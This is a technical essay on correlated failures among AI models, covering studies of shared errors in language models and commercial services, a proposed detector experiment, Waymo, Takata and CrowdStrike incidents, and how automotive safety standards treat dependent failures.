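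Adjusting for question difficulty can hide correlation between models, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, because any question that all of them missed counted as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models became visible as other companies' models were added. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of joint errors, so an analyst has to choose and defend what counts as difficulty.

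Detectors could create the same false impression. If every detector in a study were trained on the output of a generator that never draws umbrellas, all of them might miss people under umbrellas, and the analyst would conclude that such people are inherently hard to detect. The analyst would need to test detectors trained on data from other sources to discover the mistake.

#### Two studies from 2026

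Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models write solutions to 224 programming problems. If one solution fails F_i of T tests and another fails F_j, they would share F_iF_j/T failures on average if their failures were independent. The researchers divided the excess over that number by the standard deviation expected by chance. The resulting z-score averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

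The researchers conclude that failures coincide more on edge cases, but the difference is probably smaller than it looks. Each problem had about 21 edge-case tests and 10 ordinary ones, and for a given strength of correlation, the z-score grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests. The extra tests alone could raise a z-score of 2.04 to about 3.0.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple errors that weaker ones shared. The two results need not conflict, because models that rarely fail the same tests could still give the same wrong answer when they do. Mistakes in a leaderboard's answer key could also make the best models agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

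Using several sources helped, but only partly. A majority vote among three programs from different models achieved 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, compared with 27 percent for three programs from one model. The most reliable pair of models, at 97 percent, did no better than its stronger member alone, at 98 percent.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault, which was to rely on totals such as the size of a grid and ignore how the values in it were arranged. Counting coincident failures would largely miss this common-mode failure. In the students' programs, by contrast, different faults caused failures on the same input.

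Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models would fail together without knowing how their developers built them. They collected answers from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them by file compression. If two answers have a lot in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. With C for compressed size, the distance between answers x and y is

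[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two answers that compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,600 bytes together are 0.6 apart. The researchers also shuffled the characters within each answer, repeated the calculation, and used the result to remove the part of the distance that reflects only length and choice of characters.

Models whose answers were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The correlation averaged −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for their distance gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. The effect is modest, but the method needs no information about lineage. An investigator might adapt it to compare clips from two generators with secret training data, although someone would first have to show that differences between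 clips predict differences between detectors' errors.

### One set of misses, six measures

These researchers measured overlap in different ways, and the choice of measure can make the same result look alarming or trivial. Suppose Alder's and Birch's detectors each miss 100 of the same 10,000 pedestrians and have ten of those misses in common. If the misses were independent, we would expect one shared miss. The overlap is therefore ten times the number expected by chance, but only 10% of each detector's misses.

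| Measure | Used by | If independent | In this example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed joint misses divided by expected | *Picking on the Same Person* | 1 | 10 | Hides how rare joint misses are |
| z-score | Nogueira and colleagues | 0 | 9.1 | Grows with the number of tests |
| Error consistency, κ | *Beyond accuracy* | 0 | 0.09 | Includes overlap due to hard pictures |
| Share of pedestrians that exactly one detector misses | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues | 1.98% | 1.80% | Needs detectors with similar miss rates |
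| Chance that both miss, given that at least one does | Tieman and Markou, as one part of their measure | 0.5% | 5.3% | Depends on each detector's miss rate |
| Chance of the same error, given that both are wrong | Kim and colleagues | 100% | 100% | Cannot vary when the only error is a miss |

The same ten people account for both the tenfold excess and the κ of 0.09. None of the six measures can distinguish failures caused by a shared source from failures caused by hard pictures, so the experiment has to be designed to do that.

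### An experiment with several teams and several generators

None of the experiments above compares driving or robot models from teams that use the same generator against models from teams that use different ones. Jang and colleagues trained robot policies on video from several generators, but they compared the policies' average success, not whether they failed on the same trials.

Three teams and three generators would be enough for a first attempt. Each team would use its own network and real footage to train four pedestrian detectors, one with clips from each generator and one with no generated clips. It would repeat each training run with several random seeds to average out chance variation. The nine detectors trained on generated clips form 27 pairs from different teams, of which 9 share a generator and 18 do not. The average miss rate is the same in both groups because every detector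 appears in two pairs that share a generator and four that do not.

When a team switches generators, it should keep the simulated scenes, captions, filter and number of clips the same. The generators should share no known parts, which rules out pairing Cosmos 3 with the version of Wan2.2 that uses the same video encoder. The teams could add that pair later to see whether sharing an encoder matters. They could also train on the same set of clips, to measure how much more their detectors' failures overlap when they share a dataset as well as a generator.

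The test pictures should show real streets and be labeled by people. When Kim and colleagues used language models to mark other models' answers, the judges gave credit for wrong answers that matched their own. The pictures should also cover many rare scene types, chosen before training starts. If a generator mishandles 5 percent of scene types, as in the earlier three-developer example, a test with 20 types has a 36 percent chance of including none of those it mishandles. With 100 types, the chance is below 1 percent, and the test would need 10,000 pedestrians at 100 per type.

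A test of that size could reveal a blind spot as large as the one in the umbrella example but could not show that joint failures happen less than once in a billion cases. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

The main result would be the percentage of pedestrians that both detectors in a pair miss, compared between pairs that share a generator and pairs that do not. Both groups are tested on the same pedestrians, so difficulty affects them equally and does not need to be estimated. For example, if people under umbrellas are hard to see and every detector independently misses 14 percent of them, both kinds of pair jointly miss about 2 percent. If instead detectors trained on one generator's output miss 40 percent and those trained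 on the other two generators' output miss 1 percent, the average miss rate is still 14 percent, but pairs that share a generator jointly miss an average of 5.3 percent and the other pairs 0.3 percent.

The teams should also compare miss rates for each type of scene. Two detectors that each miss 40 percent of people under umbrellas may have the same problem even if they miss different people, just as the 34 programs shared one underlying fault. A robot version of the experiment could use fixed starting positions instead of pictures and run several trials from each, because small differences in movement can change the outcome.

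The strongest evidence against the worry would be a difference close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, on scene types that one generator renders badly and the others render well. Without such scene types, a difference of zero might only mean that the generators had the same faults or no serious ones. The experiment might also show that sharing a generator makes errors more correlated, with pairs that share one jointly missing more people than pairs that do not, but still fewer than pairs trained without generated clips.

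## Shared failures in systems already in use

Competing companies' AI services often get the same inputs wrong, and defective parts from a single supplier have injured people in many makes of car. No investigator has attributed any of the failures described here to a world foundation model, but they show how often separate companies' products fail together and how long it takes to find and repair a fault that many products share.

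### Inputs that every commercial service gets wrong

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied machine-learning services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It used answers collected in an earlier audit, which ran 11 public datasets through these services every year from 2020 to 2022. Each dataset tested one of three tasks: recognizing the emotion on a face, recognizing a spoken command, or judging whether a review was favorable. Three competing services attempted each task, and the researchers counted the inputs that all three got wrong.

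For five of the datasets, the table compares the proportion of such inputs with the product of the three error rates:

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Observed divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (reviews) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
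| AFNET (faces) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 6 |
| WAIMAI (reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

All 11 datasets had more joint failures than independence predicts. The ratio of actual to expected joint failures is highest for FLUENT because multiplying three small error rates gives a tiny expected number. All three services were wrong on about 300 of its 30,000 recordings, whereas independence predicts one. The best service got about 570 wrong, so for about half of its errors, a customer who tried the other two services would have found them wrong too.

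Toups and colleagues could not test whether the services shared training data or components. Toups said in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the team knew nothing about the data or models behind the services. The researchers did look for signs that some inputs were harder to classify. In one set of faces, the services failed together more often when human labelers disagreed more about the emotion, but the services also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labelers agreed about.

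Toups and colleagues also tried a model in which some inputs are hard for every service but the services otherwise fail independently. In the best fit, roughly a quarter of inputs had about 3.5 times the average error rate, which means the rest must have about a sixth of it. All three services would then fail together about 11 times as often as the product of their error rates implies (0.25 × 3.5³ + 0.75 × 0.167³), even if they shared nothing. They call these values "quite extreme" and expect that shared components explain part of the excess.

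The medical data makes the difficulty of the cases look more important. Two AI models and two dermatologists judged whether the skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant, and their answers were checked against biopsies. The dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did, although dermatologists share no software. On the photographs that both dermatologists got right, the models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent.

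The models' joint failure rate was 8.2 percent above the independent baseline for the darkest skin and 1.5 percent below it for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference. A shortage of dark-skin photographs in both models' training data could explain this pattern, but the researchers did not test that explanation, and each skin-tone group was small.

Ordinary improvements did little to fix the inputs that every service got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service made about 300 fewer errors on WAIMAI's 12,000 reviews. It corrected 78 reviews that all three services had got wrong, but it also started getting 78 others wrong that both rivals already got wrong. Across all the improvements in the study, inputs that both rivals got wrong made up 27 percent of the possible gains but only 10 percent of the actual gains. If vehicle detectors improve in the same way,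 a shared blind spot could last through several updates while average accuracy rises.

### One hiring vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study by some of the same researchers, examined companies that did share a supplier. It used records of about 4.2 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model recommended them or not based on the results. Pymetrics trained each model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, as positive examples, and on random profiles from its own database, as negative ones. Each employer therefore added its own data to the vendor's, much as a vehicle developer might add its own footage to clips from a shared generator.

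The models recommended against 41.8 percent of applications on average. If every decision were independent and had that probability, about 3 percent of people who applied for four positions would get no recommendation, but 10 percent actually got none. Among people who applied for ten positions, the expected rate was about 0.02 percent and the actual rate was 4 percent. This calculation ignores differences between positions, but the researchers' baseline allows for them, and the observed rate exceeded that baseline for every number of applications.

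Some employers used the same model, but few people applied to two employers that shared a model. Most of the excess therefore came from separate models with the same supplier.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may be specific to centralized screening.

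The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists made their résumés equally appealing apart from details such as the applicant's name and club memberships. Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts nearly independent rejections when applicants are about equally strong, whoever screens them. Real applicants differ far more, so pymetrics's applicants might have had correlated rejections even if 156 unrelated vendors had screened them.

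pymetrics also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant with every employer. Alder and Birch have no such link. And a rejection is not necessarily an error, because the records do not show who would have done the job well.

When pymetrics, the shared supplier, ran 495 of its models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, at least 52 models recommended each person. But applicants would have to try 25 models to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, whereas 10 would be enough if the models' decisions were independent. The models presumably differ partly because of the employers' own data, so developers who add plenty of real footage may also get more varied models.

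The study also found racial disparities in individual jobs that an audit of the vendor as a whole would miss. Over all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators may investigate when the ratio is below 0.8. In 10.6 percent of jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was below that threshold by a statistically significant margin. A generator that looks adequate on average across its customers could likewise cause serious problems in a few of their products.

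### One software fault in a whole fleet

Cars in one company's fleet usually run the same driving software, so one fault can affect them all. Waymo's recall reports show how quickly a developer can respond when it owns every affected vehicle.

Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature caused no trouble at school buses until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out, because the software had calculated that the car was in the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

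The failure came from the interaction between an old feature and a new prediction method. Perception had worked, since the cars detected the buses and responded to them. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company began updating the affected cars on November 5 and had updated all of them by November 17, eight weeks after the first known incident on September 22. Waymo reported 12 citations but no collisions.

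Violations continued after the update. The defects office at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Waymo about a letter that listed 19 incidents in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is examining the Austin cases too. Its report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

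The failures of the previous autumn came from the software's own calculation, while in January a person gave the car a wrong answer, though to someone on the sidewalk they would have looked alike. Investigators who merely count similar failures at several companies could therefore blame a common source for unrelated faults.

Waymo installed the new software in 12 days. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

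Restricting where self-driving cars operate can be faster than correcting their software. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down, but drove in. The same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted its whole fleet from driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for up to four years. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

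Waymo did much the same in June after finding that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that the company restricted freeway driving while it developed new software for 3,871 vehicles.

A company can impose such restrictions before it knows why its software fails. Alder could take its taxis off the road on rainy nights as soon as it learned that they failed to detect people under umbrellas, and investigate the generator later. But if every company with the same weakness did this at once, a city could have no driverless taxis on those nights.

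### Situations that are hard for any company's cars

Some situations are hard for human drivers too. In the January incident in Austin, five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the school bus.

Emergency scenes may be another example. In a letter to developers of driverless vehicles, NHTSA (2026) describes "a clear pattern" of vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency rejects the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". They may still be rare in training footage, because any one car will drive past few fires even in a city that has them every week.

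The letter names no companies, so we can't tell from it how many had the problem. The examples in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) all involve Waymo. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained about cars from both Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed. The two companies developed their software separately, and their cars were getting in firefighters' way well before NVIDIA released Cosmos. Problems like these give a baseline for how much failure to expect without a known common generator.

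A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, caused a different kind of shared failure. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage affected nearly a third of the city and put out traffic lights along major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in the same post, as quoted by Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that some had to wait for an answer because so many requests arrived at once. Some of the stopped robotaxis then blocked others.

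The cars in this case depended on a limited number of people for help, and the blackout made many cars need it at the same time. A company could have the same problem if a blind spot made its cars hesitate and call for help whenever it rained. Testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem, because each request would get a prompt answer.

The outage does not show whether other companies' cars would have coped better. Smart Cities Dive reports that Elon Musk said Tesla's robotaxis "were unaffected", but notes that they had human drivers on board. Zoox, another robotaxi company, was running only a limited, invitation-only service in the city.

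An investigator looking for evidence of monoculture in such records would need to know which companies trained on the same generator's output, and whether their cars fail in a given situation more often than other companies' cars. The investigator would also need to know how many miles each fleet drove in that situation, because a company with 3,000 cars will probably appear in more incident reports than one with 30, even if its software is better.

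### Takata's inflators and CrowdStrike's update

The Japanese supplier Takata made inflators, the devices that fill airbags with gas in a crash. Many used ammonium nitrate as the propellant without a drying agent. After years of heat and humidity, the propellant could burn too fast and burst its metal container, spraying fragments at the people in the car. Recalls in the United States eventually covered about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 carmakers. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths there.

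The scale of the defect in Takata's airbag inflators took more than a decade to establish. An inflator burst in a Honda in Alabama in 2004. Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars, and the recalls grew as more inflators burst. In 2015 Takata agreed to declare inflators in about 34 million US vehicles defective. The following year, engineers working for ten carmakers concluded that the failures came from a combination of the propellant, repeated heating, and containers that let in moisture.

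Repairs then depended on how fast factories could make new inflators. Takata could not make enough, so rival suppliers provided many of the replacements. NHTSA gave priority to older cars in hot, humid regions, where the risk was highest. Some owners temporarily received a new inflator of the same type and had to come back later for a different type. More than ten years after Honda's first recall, millions of cars still had defective inflators.

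CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers. On July 19, 2024, it sent its customers a small data file for detecting threats. The file made the software read a 21st value when the program supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

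CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not help machines that had already crashed and could not restart normally. On many of them, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key. After ten days, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its customers' Windows installations were running again. Recovery depended on how many technicians could get to the machines, whereas the Takata recall had been limited by the supply of new parts.

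According to CrowdStrike's root-cause report, the company's checks missed the fault because the program that checked such files before release was built on the same assumption as the file, that 21 values would be available. Checking clips with the model that generated them could miss errors in a similar way.

### Repairing an error that training has spread

Inflators have part numbers, and carmakers know which vehicles contain them. CrowdStrike knew which file to withdraw. A vehicle developer would need equally good records of its training data to know which clips came from a faulty generator, which version of the generator made them, and which detectors were trained on them.

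Withdrawing a faulty generator would not repair the detectors that had already learned from it, just as withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Unlike those computers, the detectors would keep running, and their owners might not know that anything was wrong. A technician cannot delete the error from a detector's weights, because the weights that affect how it recognizes umbrellas also affect everything else it recognizes. The developer normally has to retrain the detector with better data.

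Parts of the fix could go faster than the Takata recall. The owner of a generator can release a corrected version to every developer on the same day, and software updates can reach cars without a visit to a garage. New clips are also cheap. Replacing Alder's 20,000 generated clips of pedestrians on rainy nights, from the earlier example, would cost about $53,000 at NVIDIA's reported price for Data Factory. It would take about five months at the reported speed, but more computers could shorten that.

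Checking the retrained detector is harder to speed up. Each company has its own cameras, network and footage, so Birch cannot assume that Alder's correction will work in its cars. It would have to test its own detector on people under umbrellas and check that retraining had not made it worse at detecting cyclists or children. These tests would have to find side effects like the one at Waymo, where a school-bus feature had been harmless until a change elsewhere in the software.

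Developers would need real footage of the missing situation for training and testing, and the generator's owner might need it to correct the model. At first, this footage could be as scarce as Takata's replacement inflators were. Unlike inflators, however, footage can be copied, so one developer could film actors with umbrellas and share the video with all the others, if it were willing to.

Developers could also repeat the mistake of replacing a part with another of the same kind, for example by switching to a newer version of the generator trained on the same street footage. Others might not need a repair because their own footage had filled the gap. A list of the generator's customers would therefore identify which developers to warn, but not which of them had unsafe cars.

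### When one company's failure can warn the others

The first company to understand a shared fault can tell all the others what to look for, which can be a large advantage over having several unrelated faults.

Suppose a fault in a shared generator causes one accident a year in each of three companies' fleets. Engineers need to study five accidents to find the cause, and each company then needs six months to repair its cars. If the companies don't share accident data, each waits five years for its fifth accident and averages another half an accident during the repair. The three fleets have 16.5 accidents in total.

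If the three companies pool their reports, the fifth accident comes after 20 months. All three then start repairs, during which they have another 1.5 accidents together, so the total falls to 6.5. Three unrelated faults that each caused one accident a year would lead to 16.5 accidents even with pooled reports, because engineers would need five examples of each fault. With good reporting, a shared fault can therefore do less harm than three separate ones, although more companies have to make repairs at once.

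These figures assume that engineers recognize the accidents as related. CrowdStrike's customers lost their computers within minutes, which made a common cause obvious. The Takata inflators burst years apart in different makes of car, so it was easy to treat the accidents as unrelated, and it would be just as easy with Alder's and Birch's umbrella accidents. Toups and colleagues point out that a company often cannot see how other companies' systems behave, so it may not know that its own system fails the same people as theirs.

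A regulator can make that connection if it receives reports from every company. NHTSA sent its letter about emergency scenes to driverless developers as a group and planned to meet them within the month to hear their solutions. Even a developer whose cars had never blocked a fire engine could then start testing for the problem.

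## What fleet safety arguments assume about independence

A developer has to argue that its cars are safe before it has enough accident data to prove it. Some developers test two sensing systems separately and multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail at once. This estimate is right only if the systems fail independently, and training both on the same world model's output could make them fail together. Similar arithmetic applies to separate companies' fleets, but joint failures across fleets do extra harm only in some circumstances.

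### Multiplying failure rates inside one car

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published a safety argument for a design with two channels. One channel uses only cameras, the other uses only radar and lidar, and each builds a full model of the car's surroundings. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, this design cuts the driving data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

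In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) set out the arithmetic for Intel, which then owned Mobileye. If each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. A hundred test cars driving nonstop can cover 10,000 hours in less than a week, but they would need more than a century to cover 100 million. Weast calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but the paper's estimate that a human driver causes an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours would make it 2,000 times safer.

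*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), an earlier version of the argument, has three systems vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The target is at most one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. Let p be the chance that one system misses a danger, and suppose that any two systems miss it together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. The vote misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most 3cp². False alarms can also be dangerous, because another car may run into one that brakes hard for no reason. Counting them doubles the bound to 6cp².

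If c is 1, the car meets the target even if each system makes each kind of mistake once in about 77,000 hours. Testing then takes about 100,000 examples instead of a billion, by the paper's estimate. Some dependence is tolerable, since a c of 100 only requires each system to be ten times as reliable. But if two systems that each fail once in 77,000 hours always failed together, c would be 77,000.

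The argument for a small c is based on how the sensors work and doesn't consider where each system's training data comes from. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to confuse cameras. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but a camera might miss objects while lidar might detect objects that aren't there.

In Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the two channels to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. But both phones would lose service if they shared a mobile network that went down. Mobileye also ran a separate fleet of development cars for each channel, which presumably gave the channels different real recordings. That protection would weaken if engineers filled the gaps in both sets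 with output from the same generator.

### When one generator trains both channels

Ren and colleagues generated lidar data as well as video, so a developer could train a camera channel and a lidar channel on the same generated scenes. Different sensors would protect against some of the generator's errors. If the generator makes wet raincoats too dull, only the camera channel learns the mistake. But if nobody in the scenes carries an umbrella, umbrellas are missing from both the video and the lidar data. The lidar channel might still brake for any solid object in the car's path, whether or not it recognizes the object as a person.

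Suppose 1 percent of each channel's failures happen in situations the generator left out, where both channels fail. The car would then have a joint failure about once in a million hours instead of once in 100 million. By Weast's estimate for human drivers, that would make it 20 times as safe as a person instead of 2,000 times. Tests of each channel alone would still show one failure in 10,000 hours. Even running both channels together for 30,000 hours would give the company only about a 3 percent chance of seeing a joint failure.

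Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula. If each channel fails with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

p_system ≈ ρp + p²

The correlation ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. In the example above, ρ is only about 0.01, but the first term is still 100 times as large as the second. For a channel that fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the failure rates is roughly right only if ρ is no more than about 0.0001.

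A correlation this low is very hard to confirm. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so confirming a ρ as small as p takes on the order of 1/p² observations. As Gottschalk and colleagues point out, testing the whole system directly takes about as many. Testing the channels separately therefore saves effort only if the developer has another good reason to believe they are independent.

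Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between small image classifiers. Two networks that learned to read handwritten letters from the same examples had a correlation of 0.71. When each learned from a separate half of the data, the correlation fell to 0.58. Changing the network design or the method of setting the starting weights made almost no difference. These networks got about one letter in ten wrong, so the figures don't carry over to cars. They do suggest that separate training data reduces correlation but can leave much of it in place.

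Some architectures that look redundant would give little protection against errors from a shared source of training data. Kirchner et al. (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose a network with a separate encoder for each type of sensor data, and compare this separation to the protection against common causes that car safety standards require. But if all the encoders learn from the same generated scenes, they can have the same gaps. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which switches to a safe fallback path when at least two safety checks, each using a different sensor channel, find a problem. If all but one of the channels miss the same pedestrian, these checks won't trigger the fallback, though another part of the system, which combines all the sensors, might still react.

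A more promising option is a channel that doesn't learn from data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design in which simpler algorithms without AI run alongside the learned perception models as a backup. A rule that stops the car for anything solid in its lane can't pick up a blind spot from generated video, but the car would probably brake more often for harmless objects such as plastic bags. Developers who don't want that could train one learned channel without generated clips, or with clips from an unrelated generator, although unrelated generators may still handle the same rare scenes poorly.

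### What the standards ask

Four standards cover most of this topic, three of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) has a clause on analyzing dependent failures and an annex on identifying them. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines failures as dependent if the probability that they occur together or in succession is not the product of their separate probabilities. Misses that come from a shared generator fit that definition, even if they happen months apart.

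ISO 26262 also limits how much credit a developer can take for redundancy. A developer who splits a safety requirement between two channels may be able to build each to a lower integrity level, with less demanding development work. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the standard allows this only if each channel meets the original requirement by itself. But ISO 26262 does not cover a system's nominal performance, so a detector that works as designed but never learned to recognize people under umbrellas may not count as malfunctioning.

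ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fills that gap by covering hazards that arise because a function is badly specified or doesn't perform well enough. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that the standard requires developers to search for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, such as an open umbrella at night. Developers must then test known dangerous scenarios, gather evidence about unknown ones, and monitor vehicles after release. Betschinske and colleagues accept separate test targets for each redundant channel only if an analysis shows that the channels have no failure modes in common.

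A blind spot can also undermine the statistics. In ISO 21448's example of an automatic braking system, the number of unwanted braking events follows a Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. Failures that happen only on wet nights come in clusters, so a long test in a dry month could have none and still be a poor guide to the failure rate in a wet month.

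ISO/PAS 8800 covers training data most extensively. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the standard covers a dataset from requirements through design and testing to maintenance, and links each safety requirement for an AI system to requirements for its data. A developer can use these links to look up what the data must contain to meet a requirement such as "detect pedestrians in rain", or to find which safety requirements depend on a faulty batch of clips.

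ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), offers no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, and a training-data generator seems to be such a tool. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts published driving datasets partly by whether they are real or synthetic. Recording only that distinction would not fill the gap, because two companies that both write "synthetic" could be using the same generator or two unrelated ones.

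UL 4600 instead centers on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is safe for a stated use (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). A developer could include its choice of generator in that argument. The current edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), applies to a single vehicle or to one in a team, such as a platoon of trucks driving close together. Alder's and Birch's taxis are not a team, because they are in different cities and have different owners.

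All four standards are scoped to the safety of a particular vehicle, system or team. ISO 26262 also has rules for projects that several companies develop together, so it could help a carmaker ask a supplier where its clips came from, but it would not lead the carmaker to ask whether a competitor uses the same clips.

There is still time to change this. On October 14, 2026, ISO sent out a draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* for a 12-week ballot. Part 8 covers supporting processes such as joint development and confidence in software tools. Part 9, which covers dependent failures, was less advanced, and comments on a working draft closed in March. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL did not expect the new edition before 2027 and listed AI among the topics it needed to cover. A second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*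 was at the working-draft stage in July. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists a proposal for a separate part of ISO/PAS 8800 on definitions and concepts, which could at least define a term for a shared generator.

### Ten fleets with the same average risk

Suppose ten companies each run a fleet, and each fleet has a 5 percent chance of a particular blind spot. The expected number of fleets with the blind spot is 0.5, whether or not the companies share a generator. As in the earlier calculation with three developers, sharing changes only how the failures are distributed.

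The table compares independent fleets with two kinds of sharing. In the middle column, the generator has a 10 percent chance of causing the blind spot, and each developer then has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. In the last column, the generator has a 5 percent chance of causing it, and every developer then inherits it.

| Fleets with the blind spot | Independent | Shared generator, half inherit | Shared generator, all inherit |
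|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 90.0% | 95% |
| One to four | 40.1% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Five to nine | 0.006% | 6.2% | 0% |
| All ten | Almost 0% | 0.01% | 5% |

A year in which at least five of the ten fleets have the blind spot is therefore about 800 times as likely if one generator determines the outcome for all of them as it is if their outcomes are independent. The probability is slightly higher still in the middle column, so a shared generator can cause such a year even if the developers' models aren't identical.

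The danger falls sharply if developers usually correct the generator's mistakes. Suppose the generator has a 50 percent chance of causing the blind spot, but each developer inherits it only one time in ten. The average is still 0.5 fleets out of ten, but the chance that five or more have the blind spot is 0.08 percent, about 13 times the chance if the fleets were independent.

Having many possible blind spots also makes the total vary less. Suppose there are 100, arising independently of one another, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing in any given fleet. The ten fleets then have an average of 50 blind spots between them, counting each blind spot once for every fleet that has it. If the fleets are independent, the total has about a 96 percent chance of falling between 36 and 64. If all ten always inherit the same blind spots, the range with about the same probability is 10 to 90.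 Bad years are still worse when the fleets share blind spots, but the difference is much smaller than with a single possible blind spot.

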